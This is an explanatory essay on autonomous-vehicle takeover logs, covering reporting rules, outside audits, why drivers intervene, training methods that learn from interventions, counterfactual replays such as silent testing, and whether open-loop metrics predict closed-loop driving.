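The sceptics' case is strong against a bare count of takeovers but weaker against a record of what the software would have done. In the example, accurate replays of all 125 takeovers would find five prevented collisions for Company A and 18 for Company B, reversing the misleading ranking by takeover count. Company A's 95 unnecessary takeovers would add nothing to its total, so it would have no reason to make its drivers wait before taking over.

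The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) describes a draft rule that would have required companies to report the type of incident each transfer of control had prevented. The DMV deleted that requirement before adopting the rule. The companies could have given only estimates, but readers could have used them to distinguish takeovers that prevented a collision from those that made no difference.

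During the latest revision, the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed that companies applying for a driverless test permit describe the causes of every disengagement in the previous year and what they had done to fix them. The DMV would have learned more about each event, but not what the car would have done next. The industry opposed expanding disengagement reports, and under the final version companies report system failures instead.

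Replays instead give a company an incentive to choose a lenient simulator, because that improves its result. Suppose other drivers in Company B's simulator always notice its car and brake in time, which removes 14 of its 18 predicted collisions. Company B would publish four simulated contacts against Company A's five and look safer again. An outsider would need to know how the simulator works to see the problem.

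### What the law requires companies to log

The main logging and reporting rules cover changes of control, failures or crashes. None of the rules below requires a system to keep computing actions during a takeover and save them.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2014 to 2026 | A reportable disengagement during testing | Location, circumstances and, from 2018, who initiated it |
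| California, from 2026 | A takeover in response to a system failure | Time, place and cause |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre | The event, its time and, for some events, the reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring in a high-risk AI system | Automatic logs |
| US federal crash reporting order | A qualifying crash with automation in use during the previous 30 seconds | Details of the vehicle, the crash and its outcome |

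The UN regulation comes closest to requiring a full list of takeovers. Its recorder has to distinguish, for example, between a driver who switched the system off and one who overrode it by steering. An investigator could then tell who was in control at a given moment. But the recorder doesn't have to store the path the car had planned, either before or after the driver stepped in.

The EU AI Act covers human control in Article 14 and logging in Article 12. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can disregard or override an output, or stop the system. If a person rejects a proposed output, a log of outputs would already show what the system would have done. However, Article 12 sets only general purposes for the log and leaves most of the detail to the provider. Neither article applies directly to cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law, although the Commission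 must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

The US order has the most serious gap for this purpose because it requires companies to report crashes but not the takeovers that prevent them. California's new rules have the same gap because they require companies to send the state the same federal crash reports.

After a reported system failure, California's DMV may ask for sensor data and the steering, braking and acceleration commands from up to 30 seconds before the event. These commands could show that the car was accelerating towards a stopped lorry when the driver took over, but not whether it would have braked a second later. The DMV's list of what it may request is open-ended, so it could also ask for outputs from after the takeover if the company had saved them.

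The rules also require each test car to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in automated mode, and the company must keep that data for three years. The rules do not require this when a takeover prevents a collision, so a company could delete the data needed to replay the takeover before a regulator knew it had happened.

### What an outside audit would need

A company that holds the only copy of a log can also choose which part to show. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video before the dragging. Investigators could check the injured person and other evidence from that incident, whereas the only evidence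 of a simulated contact is in the company's files.

California now requires a safety case, which is a company's structured argument, with evidence, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Some commenters objected on confidentiality grounds, and the DMV plans to address this through contracts, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington. But companies only have to describe their evidence, not submit all of it. An expert could find a weak argument but would need the company's help to rerun a takeover.

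The DMV can also request the version number of the software involved in an incident, but that isn't enough for a replay. A credible audit would need at least these conditions:

1. The car automatically records every change of control, and the company deposits this list with the auditor before reviewing the events.
2. The company keeps the sensor data, the software version, its internal memory and its outputs from before each takeover until several seconds after it.
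3. The auditor chooses which takeovers to replay, with some of them picked at random.
4. The auditor first reruns the seconds before each takeover and checks that the software produces the same commands as it did on the road.
5. The auditor can change the simulator's assumptions, especially about how other people would react, and publishes the effect on the results.

The list of control changes makes omissions much easier to find. If a company had left 5% of its takeovers out of its records, an auditor who checked 59 random entries from the car's list against those records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. The UN regulation's recorder already produces such a list for the systems it covers.

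Rerunning the seconds before the takeover tests whether the auditor has the right software and inputs. If the car braked on the road but accelerates in the rerun, something is missing and the rest of the replay is unreliable. If the software uses random numbers, the auditor would have to reuse the same ones or run it many times and compare the range of results.

A company could allow all of this without publishing its software. The auditor could work on the company's own computers under a confidentiality contract and release only the results, along with the mileage and road types. For Company B, the auditor would report that simulated contacts ranged from four, the company's own figure, to 18, depending on how quickly other drivers reacted.

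## Whether a takeover shows that the machine was wrong

A replay can show whether a car would have hit something if its driver had not taken over. Training methods such as RLIF and proxy value propagation penalize the machine's action without that check, on the assumption that the person had a good reason to take over and did so in time. Studies of real drivers cast doubt on both parts of that assumption.

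### Why people take over

For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT annotated 18,928 disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot. They found "tricky situations", meaning road conditions that could in theory lead to a crash, in 8,729 of them. The other 54% involved no such situation.

Even a tricky situation is often poor evidence of an error. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated 90.6% of these situations and prevented them from developing. In another 4.5%, or about 390 cases, they reacted quickly to something that had already happened. When a driver anticipates a problem, the software never has to handle it, so the log can't show how well it would have done so.

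Fridman and colleagues found no late responses, which is hard to believe of drivers in general. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objects that the data contained no crashes, that some participants were volunteers from Tesla forums, and that the researchers had screened and trained others. These objections weaken the claim that Autopilot users stay alert, but they matter less for the finding that most disengagements happened in undemanding conditions.

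A larger and newer dataset gives a similar picture. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They sorted the clips by what the car was doing:

| Situation | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
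| Stopping for a red light or stop sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 | 2% |

About 60% of the takeovers involved a turn, a stop or a lane change, many of which the system could not perform. The categories are approximate, since a second round of labelling agreed with the first on only 79% of the clips checked.

Video shows what a driver did but not why. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked 17 Porsche employees to say their reasons aloud after each intervention on their daily commute. The assistance system controlled only the car's speed. The drivers made 3,335 interventions in 4,334 km, or one every 1.3 km. They sometimes intervened because the system had wrong map or sensor data, and sometimes because it wasn't designed for the situation. Most often, the system was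 working as intended but the driver wanted something different, such as a higher speed through a bend.

The examples in this table come from interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving, reported in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023).

| Reason | Example | Was the machine's action wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The car swerved towards a vehicle in the next lane | Very probably |
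| Discomfort | The car braked later than the driver would have | Perhaps not; the driver was "pretty sure it would stop" |
| Impatience | The driver was late and the car obeyed the traffic laws | No |
| Embarrassment | The driver feared that a bystander would see a clumsy turn | Unknown, because the car never made the turn |
| Navigation | The car wanted to take a pointless detour | The route was wrong, but the driving may have been safe |
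| Routine handback | The driver wanted to park in a driveway | No, the system couldn't do it |

RLIF would give the last action before each of these takeovers the same penalty of −1. That penalty is useful when the car swerved, but it teaches the car to speed when the driver took over because they were running late. Nordhoff and De Winter also note that some of the takeovers made out of fear may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. They recruited volunteers online and did not count takeovers, so their interviews can't show how common each reason is.

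Takeovers still contain some information about the machine. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over. They then used it to simulate one second of human driving before each takeover, and compared the simulated ratio of closing speed to gap with the assisted car's actual ratio. For each 0.01 per second by which the actual ratio exceeded the simulated one, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. So drivers were more likely to step in when the car failed to brake as a person would. But adding this measure only slightly improved predictions of when a takeover would happen, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

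### Sorting takeovers by cause

A developer could ask every driver for a reason, but a commute in the Porsche study produced about 20 interventions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried to sort takeovers automatically. They started from 2,843 disengagements in tests on the streets of Beijing and Guangzhou, and distinguished three kinds:

- The driving policy failed.
- The driver took over casually, with no fault to correct.
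- Something other than the policy failed, as when the sensors missed rubbish on the road.

DRARL looks for another road user who did something the policy had not encountered in training. A network trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the road user's actual position had a probability below 0.01%, DRARL treats the behaviour as new to the policy. It defines the cause as the period from the earliest such moment to the takeover. If DRARL finds no such moment, it leaves the takeover out of training.

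In tests, DRARL correctly found no policy failure in 92.5% of 2,400 casual cases and 94.7% of 600 cases with another fault. The casual cases were moments from ordinary driving that Zhou and colleagues assumed to be casual takeovers. For the other 600, they put rubbish on a simulated road and had a program stop for it. No impatient or nervous person took part, so the test shows that DRARL rarely raises a false alarm in uneventful traffic, but not that it can recognise a driver's motive.

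DRARL would also discard some takeovers in which the driver was right to step in. A policy can make a mistake when everyone around it behaves normally, for example by steering into a bus lane, and DRARL would classify the driver's takeover as casual.

The sorting does help with the failures it can find. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy on simulated versions of these cases, starting from the moment the cause began. In scenes where a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, the policy passed 82% of tests, compared with 55% for one trained directly on replayed logs. When they started the simulation at the takeover itself, training brought almost no improvement, because the policy had usually made its mistake by then.

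### How late corrections distort the record

A takeover can be justified and still come too late to be a good example. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the takeovers, it reached a lower point in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

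That doesn't prove that the drivers were slow, because braking takes time to work. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. It keeps falling until the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, by more than 5² / 20 = 1.25 metres per second squared. But a policy that copies the log will also learn to start braking when the gap is already small. If a company also encouraged its test drivers to wait, its training data would contain more of these late responses.

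Drivers also overcorrect. In one of the Porsche recordings, the car slowed down early for two lower speed limits, and the driver pressed the accelerator four times. The driver had wanted a later, smoother deceleration, which neither the car nor the driver produced. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, estimate what the driver wanted in two steps. They first stretch the intervention backwards along the road, using this formula for each recorded position *d*:

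*d*′ = *d* − 0.5 (*d*<sub>end</sub> − *d*)

If the driver pressed the pedal from 100 to 140 metres along the route, the stretched version runs from 80 to 140 metres. The start can move by at most the distance the car travels in three seconds. The method then averages the result with the car's original speed and smooths it. In a driving simulator, 43 people intervened less often and were more satisfied with this version than with the original. Takeovers due to preference are the useful ones for a developer who wants to suit a particular driver. In that case, calling the machine "wrong" means only that this driver disliked what it did.

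### ValueFormer's allowance for delay

Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) deal with delay in *ValueFormer* by changing the label on the seconds around a takeover. They work at Chef Robotics, where a two-armed robot assembles sandwiches from six ingredients. ValueFormer is a separate network that monitors the robot and estimates whether it is making a mistake. Its training data includes a record of when an operator was in control.

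Sa and colleagues assume that a mistake begins 1.5 seconds before the operator takes over. They exclude the stretch from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, because they can't tell whether the robot was already in trouble. The "mistake" label ends 3 seconds after the takeover starts. Suppose an operator takes control at 20 seconds and lets go at 28:

| Time (s) | In control | Label |
|---|---|---|
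| 0 to 15 | Policy | Good |
| 15 to 18.5 | Policy | Excluded |
| 18.5 to 20 | Policy | Mistake |
| 20 to 23 | Human | Mistake |
| 23 to 28 | Human | Good |
| After 28 | Policy | Good |

If the robot fumbled the lettuce at 19 seconds, the label is right, whereas the fumble would have counted as good in the raw record of the takeover. If it fumbled at 17 seconds, the fumble gets no label, but the network doesn't learn that fumbling is fine. A mistake at 14 seconds would still count as good.

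ValueFormer also estimates the robot's progress, and the target for this estimate changes gradually. Sa and colleagues multiply the normal value by a factor that falls from 1 at 15 seconds to 0.2 at 18.5 seconds. The factor stays at 0.2 until 24 seconds, halfway through the takeover, and rises back to 1 by 28 seconds. Neither target requires knowing what action the policy would have taken while the human was in control.

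With only the smaller set of hand-made labels, ValueFormer flagged 35% of mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding the takeover labels raised this to 95% at the same false-alarm rate, and the typical warning came 2.4 seconds before the takeover instead of 1.2. But the test counted every takeover as a mistake, so predicting a needless one would count as a success. The result therefore shows that ValueFormer could predict takeovers, but not whether they were justified.

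Sa and colleagues also used ValueFormer to retrain the robot's policy. One version ignored the robot's own actions wherever ValueFormer detected a mistake. It completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 for a version that simply gave more weight to human corrections. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time.

### Moving the human's correction earlier

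Ren and colleagues (November 2026) address late and needless takeovers together, using their 11,162 takeover segments from production cars. Of the raw logs, 35.8% concerned navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacle avoidance. The method looks for a better path the car could have taken, instead of deciding whether each driver was right.

1. **Create candidate paths.** For each moment, the system takes the deployed model's 32 six-second paths and makes three randomly altered copies of each. It adds the path the car really followed and five versions of that path with the driver's correction moved earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. This gives 134 candidates.
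2. **Score the candidates.** A separate network gives each one a score for how desirable it is in that scene.
3. **Replace some training targets.** Normally the target is the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, the system substitutes the best candidate if it beats the recorded path by more than 0.1 points.
4. **Retrain the planner.** The model learns to produce the new targets. The parts that process camera and laser data stay the same.

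To move a correction earlier, the system cuts off the start of the recorded path. Suppose a car is heading towards a street cleaner, and the driver takes over after two seconds and steers left. The recorded path has two seconds of driving straight on, followed by four seconds of steering round the cleaner. If *p*(*s*) is the car's recorded position after *s* seconds, the version shifted by Δ seconds is:

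*p*(*s* + Δ) − *p*(Δ)

With Δ = 1.5, the new path begins at the car's current position and starts to curve left after half a second. Another 1.5 seconds of logged driving fill the end of the path.

A manoeuvre that was safe where the driver made it may not be safe 20 metres earlier. The system drops a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its direction by more than 30°. Some of the remaining paths still left the road in two of the four examples Ren and colleagues illustrate. The model's own proposals provide alternatives in such cases, and when the driver did not need to take over.

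The scoring network learns partly from how people drive. It gets a high reward for preferring the candidate closest to the recorded path, but this counts only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover. For those seconds, a second loss pushes the recorded path's score below a kind of average for the alternatives:

log(1 + exp(*s*<sub>recorded</sub> − *s*<sub>alternatives</sub>))

If the alternatives score 0, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.31 when the recorded path's score drops from 1 to −1. The recorded path contains both the machine's approach and the driver's late correction, so the network learns that something else was probably better than the whole sequence.

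Ren and colleagues tested each retrained model by having it drive the car in 587 of their rebuilt takeover scenes. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks for collisions and valid output.

| | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.87% | 86.94% | 40.82% | 42.55% |
| Direct imitation of the logs | 75.30% | 84.90% | 38.78% | 63.83% |
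| Ren and colleagues' method | 81.60% | 92.65% | 51.02% | 72.34% |

The number of successful scenes rose from 416 to 442 with imitation and to 479 with the full method. Copying imperfect takeovers therefore still helped, but it gave less than half the improvement of the full method. Imitation also made the car slightly worse at handling cut-ins and passing obstacles. That would fit with drivers sometimes having reacted late or overruled a sensible plan, although the losses come to only about six scenes.

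The earlier corrections seem to matter. The success rate was 75.25% with one version shifted half a second earlier, 75.93% with three shifted versions, and 81.48% with all five, on a slightly different set of scenes. Nearly all the gain came from adding the shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds, so many drivers may have corrected the car at least two seconds later than was ideal. Limiting the replacements also helped. The full method replaced 34% of the targets before takeovers. When Ren and colleagues removed the limits, it replaced 78%, and success fell by two percentage points.

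They compared these settings on the same scenes they used for the main result, so 81.60% may be a little too high. Because every scene came from a takeover, the test can't show whether the new model drives worse on an uneventful trip.

### Why Ren and colleagues don't label the machine's plan as bad

Ren and colleagues could have used the logs to pair each driver's path with the plan the car was following and mark the plan as worse. They decided against it because the car follows only about 0.1 seconds of each six-second plan before the next one replaces it. A driver who takes over has therefore seen the result of many short pieces from different plans. The rest of the latest plan might have been dangerous, or it might have contained the same correction the driver was about to make.

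They tested this choice by training the scoring network in three ways, then using each version to retrain the driving model. They took the idea for the paired version from TakeAD, which trains a simulated car to prefer an expert program's action to its own. All three versions learned to rate paths more highly when they were close to the recorded driving.

| Extra training for the scoring network | Success in 591 scenes |
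|---|---|
| None | 77.16% |
| Paired: the recorded path is better than the model's plan | 76.31% |
| Unpaired: the recorded path before a takeover is undesirable | 81.39% |

The paired labels gave no benefit over no preference labels, while the unpaired ones gained about 25 scenes. For long plans and ordinary drivers, this is good evidence against assuming that the recorded path is better than the machine's.

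But the two kinds of label also differ in how they treat the recorded path, which includes the late correction. The paired version labels that path good, and the unpaired version labels it bad. The paired version may have failed because it labelled late corrections as good, not because it labelled plans that the car never carried out as bad. A test that paired the machine's plan with an earlier correction would help to separate the two explanations.

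The result is also weak evidence about the original TakeAD, whose labels come from a program instead of ordinary drivers and train the driving policy directly. It is even weaker evidence about proxy value methods, because they label single steering and speed commands. The 76.31% is the figure for Ren and colleagues' adaptation, and the comparison included neither TakeAD nor a proxy value method.

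### When the overridden action is a sound negative label

The objection about unexecuted plans is much weaker when actions are short. Peng and colleagues' delivery robot acted in steps of a fifth of a second. When an operator takes over at one of these steps, the rejected action is one the robot would have carried out in full. That action is also likely to resemble the previous one, whose effect the operator has just seen. The operator has therefore judged something very close to the action that gets the negative label.

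The operator matters as much as the length of the action. Schwager and colleagues (2026) decided against standard methods of learning from interventions because those methods need an expert who intervenes consistently, which they didn't expect of average drivers. A trained robot operator comes much closer, because their only job is to watch the task and they don't have to worry about being late or what other road users think. Cai and colleagues' simulated expert was also consistent, and their policy did far worse when a random action replaced the machine's rejected one. For short actions and an expert with clear standards, this result is stronger evidence than Ren and colleagues' comparison, because the experiment changed only the rejected action.

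It is harder to take over at the right time. An operator who waits until the gripper has clearly missed gives good evidence of a mistake, but the robot's action at that moment may already be part of its recovery. After a delay of 1.5 seconds, the robot has taken seven or eight actions since the one that caused the trouble. An operator who acts earlier can prevent the miss, but has less evidence that it would have happened. The same was true of the drivers in the MIT study whenever they anticipated a problem.

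Showing the operator what the machine is about to do, as Cai and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues did, reduces this conflict. The operator can reject a path that leads into an obstacle before the machine follows it, so the takeover is early but still responds to the plan itself. The negative label is then much more likely to be correct for the action at the moment of takeover. But proxy value methods also apply that label to the machine's proposals at every later step, when the operator has already moved the robot somewhere else.

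## How long a would-have action stays valid

Each action the policy proposes during a takeover accurately records what it would do in the current scene. But the human has been changing that scene, so later proposals no longer show what the policy would have done if it had stayed in control.

Let *o*<sub>human</sub>(*t*) be what the sensors observe *t* seconds into the takeover, and *o*<sub>policy</sub>(*t*) what they would have observed if the policy π had kept control. The log contains π(*o*<sub>human</sub>(*t*)), but the action the policy would have taken is π(*o*<sub>policy</sub>(*t*)). The two observations are the same at the moment of takeover. After that they diverge, and the sensors record only *o*<sub>human</sub>(*t*).

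### Three seconds of braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a stopped van 60 metres ahead. The driver takes over and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, while the policy would have kept the car at the same speed. After *t* seconds, the car would have covered 15*t* metres under the policy, but has actually covered 15*t* − ½ × 3 × *t*² metres. The difference is 1.5*t*² metres.

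| Time since takeover | Distance between the paths | Real car: distance to van | Real car: braking needed | Policy's car: distance to van | Policy's car: braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 46.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 45 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 6 m | 36 m | 1.1 m/s² | 30 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 3 s | 13.5 m | 28.5 m | 0.6 m/s² | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² |

The braking needed to stop the car just short of the van is a steady deceleration equal to the car's speed squared divided by twice its distance from the van.

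An object's width in a camera image is inversely proportional to its distance. If the policy had been driving, the van would look 3% wider than in the recorded image after one second, 20% wider after two and 90% wider after three. If the policy proposes gentle braking at three seconds, that is sensible for the recorded car, which is moving at 6 metres per second with 28.5 metres to spare. It doesn't show what the policy would do at 15 metres per second with 15 metres left, where stopping would take nearly all the grip that tyres have on a dry road. Because the driver has already dealt with the danger, the log can make the policy look better than it is.

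The opposite mistake is also possible. The policy keeps replanning, so it might have started braking after one second even if its plan at takeover was to hold speed.

If the human's acceleration differs from the policy's by a constant amount *a*, the paths are *d* metres apart after √(2*d*/*a*) seconds. A one-metre separation takes 1.4 seconds when *a* is 1 metre per second squared, 0.8 seconds when it is 3, and 0.5 seconds when it is 8, as in an emergency stop. So a would-have action does not stay valid for a fixed time. If the driver takes over and does almost what the policy would have done, the record can stay useful for much longer.

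Cai and colleagues found a similar limit in the reverse case, when they copied a human's correction into the states the machine was heading for. Their simulated car learned best when they stopped copying after 0.4 seconds. If the human's and machine's accelerations differ by 3 metres per second squared, their paths are only 24 centimetres apart after that time.

Other people also respond to the real car. In the same example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb 40 metres from where the driver took over sees the car slowing and steps out after two seconds. Under the policy, the car would have arrived two-thirds of a second later, still at full speed, but a pedestrian who saw it coming would probably have waited. If the policy later proposes braking for the pedestrian, it is responding to a situation the driver's braking caused.

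For a robot arm, the separation can be sudden. If an operator opens the gripper and a mug drops, the policy's task is different at the next step.

### A virtual car with a short life

Engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt designed a form of shadow mode to address this problem. Wachenfeld and Winner proposed it as "virtual assessment of automation in field operation", or VAAFO, according to *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021). Wang developed and implemented the approach in a doctoral thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021).

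Unlike in ordinary shadow mode, the software's actions in VAAFO move a virtual car:

1. A human or another automated system drives the real car.
2. A virtual car runs in parallel. Its software receives the real sensor data but cannot reach the real steering, throttle or brakes.
3. As the two cars separate, the system recalculates where surrounding objects are in relation to the virtual car.
4. The virtual car exists only for a limited time, its lifetime. A second setting, the birth cycle, governs when new virtual cars start.
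5. Triggers pick out moments when the virtual car may be in danger. A ring buffer, which is a store that continually overwrites its oldest data, makes it possible to keep the seconds leading up to them.

The third step is a coordinate transformation. In the braking example, the real car's sensors measure the van at 36 metres after two seconds. The virtual car is 6 metres further on, so its software should receive a distance of 30 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second instead of 9. If the virtual car has also turned, the system has to rotate the scene:

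*p*<sub>virtual</sub> = *R*(−θ)(*p*<sub>real</sub> − *d*)

Here *p*<sub>real</sub> is an object's position as seen from the real car, *d* is the virtual car's displacement, θ is how far it has turned relative to the real car, and *R* is a rotation.

This works for a list of detected objects, but it cannot add a cyclist who is hidden behind the van from the real car and would be visible from the virtual one. It also doesn't produce the camera image that a policy trained directly on images would need.

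A longer lifetime can reveal dangers that develop slowly, but it lets the virtual car move further from the real one. If, for illustration, each virtual car lasted three seconds and a new one started every second, three would run at once, and in the braking example the oldest would end up 13.5 metres from the real car. A one-second lifetime would limit the separation to 1.5 metres but miss any danger that takes two seconds to develop. Even the three-second car would disappear before it hit the van at four seconds. The test therefore needs to measure how dangerous the situation has become, rather than wait for a virtual crash. Wang developed a criticality index to make the triggers precise. The braking needed in the table above is a simpler measure of this kind, not Wang's index.

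Weber and colleagues describe the filtering as four modules. The first compares the virtual car's intended path with the human's and passes on any case where the positions differ by more than a threshold. The second corrects the model of the surroundings, either during the drive or afterwards, because the difference may come from a sensing error rather than a bad driving decision. The third applies measures of criticality, and the fourth saves the remaining cases in a database.

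Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, used two simulated cases and one from a real road to establish where the approach can be applied. They conclude that the triggers can discover critical situations while the car is driving, including unsafe ones that nobody had listed beforehand. Three cases are enough to show that the method runs and that its triggers can work, but too few to show how many dangers it misses or how many false alarms it raises, which a regulator would want to know before relying on it.

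Weber and colleagues note that the recorded road users don't react to the virtual car, so someone has to remove false collisions by hand. The database also suits only the driving system that was running silently during the recording, they write, because a different system would have departed from the human's path at other moments. They add that the method is limited to what one car's sensors could detect.

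Silent testing avoids most of these problems when it checks perception alone. *Verification and validation*, a page on Wang's research, describes a test of software that detects lane markings. The markings are in the same place whoever is steering, so testers can check the software's output at any moment against the road the camera recorded. Tesla's triggers are closer to this kind of test. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company has made more than 200 of them to detect errors in, for example, the predicted positions and speeds of surrounding objects. Ullrich and colleagues add that moving from silent testing to live driving requires a safety argument, and that Tesla has given no information about its own.

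### Whether open-loop agreement predicts driving

An open-loop comparison ignores the separation. Developers need virtual cars largely because close agreement with the human's actions doesn't reliably mean good driving.

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found in driving simulations that two models with identical prediction errors could differ greatly in how well they drove. Prediction error matched driving performance more closely with better-chosen test data and a better error measure.

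*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later warnings. In a 2023 planning competition, the method that ranked first in open-loop tests did poorly in closed-loop ones. The following year, a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic. Cars mostly keep doing what they were already doing, so a network can predict the next few seconds well without being able to drive.

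The Bosch team then collected published results for planners that other researchers had tested both ways. The closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. A car's driving score depends on how much of each route it completes, with deductions for collisions and other infractions.

| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
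|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Combined score | 8 | 0.90 |

A value of −1 in the first row would mean that the closer a planner's path was to the human's, the better it drove. The planner with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score. The seven pairs of results that Wang and colleagues list give a correlation of −0.14, not −0.36, but with so few planners, neither figure can be distinguished from zero.

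The other rows come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that asks what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds while the recorded traffic carried on as before. Its combined score is:

*N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*E*) / 12

*N* measures avoidance of at-fault collisions, *D* staying on the road, *T* time to collision, *C* comfort and *E* progress. *N* and *D* multiply the rest of the score, so a serious failure in either can reduce the scene's score to zero.

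A correlation of 0.90 is a large improvement on measuring distance from the human, but with only eight planners, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differ in their sensors, networks and training data, and the same planner's closed-loop score can vary by about five points from run to run. The low correlation for avoiding collisions is partly a ceiling effect, because all eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure.

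The planner SafeDrive scored best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came third on the combined open-loop score and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which can incur Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the closed-loop scores come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately and allows more time. Caution could still have left the car stuck behind other traffic.

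They also suggest how small differences could grow. A planner that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score. Over a whole route, the same slowness can make the car miss a green light, fall further behind and run out of time. They call this the snowball effect and present it as a possible cause, since correlations alone can't establish causation.

Two other recent benchmarks show why open-loop and closed-loop tests can't replace each other. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners in scenes based on real traffic. The planner with the largest path error also drove worst in closed loop, so an open-loop test with varied and difficult scenes can identify a very poor planner. But path error did not reliably rank the other four. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, two planners had closed-loop driving scores within 0.02 of each other. One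 got further along the route by driving more aggressively, and the other committed fewer infractions. Open-loop replay can't reveal that trade-off, because the log fixes how far the car gets.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an open-loop comparison also penalises valid alternatives. For example, it penalises a plan to wait behind a parked van when the driver passed it. The survey treats NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends combining at least one test on real logs with one in which traffic reacts.

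Open-loop results are more trustworthy within one family of models than across families. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as the company increased data and computing power for one design, but the relationship did not hold across different designs. So a developer can reasonably use open-loop error to discard weak versions of its own planner, but a regulator comparing two companies can't learn much from it.

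For takeover logs, the NAVSIM results support checking whether the policy's plan at the moment of takeover would hit anything or leave the road. This is a much better guide than measuring how far the plan is from what the driver did. That plan is also the last one the policy made before the human changed the scene.

### What reconstructed scenes and world models add

Closed-loop tests are more faithful to real driving, but for safety they have to be run in simulation, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes. Reconstructed scenes like those Ren and colleagues made from takeover logs solve the problem that VAAFO's coordinate transformation leaves open for camera-based policies, because the van gets wider in the image as the simulated car approaches it. The rendering is most reliable near the path the real car drove. Further away, the simulator has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, such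 as the side of the van that faced away from the driver.

A learned world model is a network trained to predict the next observation from the current one and the car's action. It can continue the scene beyond the recording and generate traffic that responds to the policy. But each prediction becomes the input for the next, so the model's errors can accumulate much as a policy's do. A generated pedestrian may also move believably without doing what the real one would have done.

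*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence when it is more forgiving than reality and hides a failure, and a false alarm when it produces a failure that would not happen on the road. The paper reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality. Most tried to reduce those differences, and 94% included some measurement or validation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Realistic images alone don't establish that the policy would brake at the same moment as it would on the road, or that the test would give the right result.

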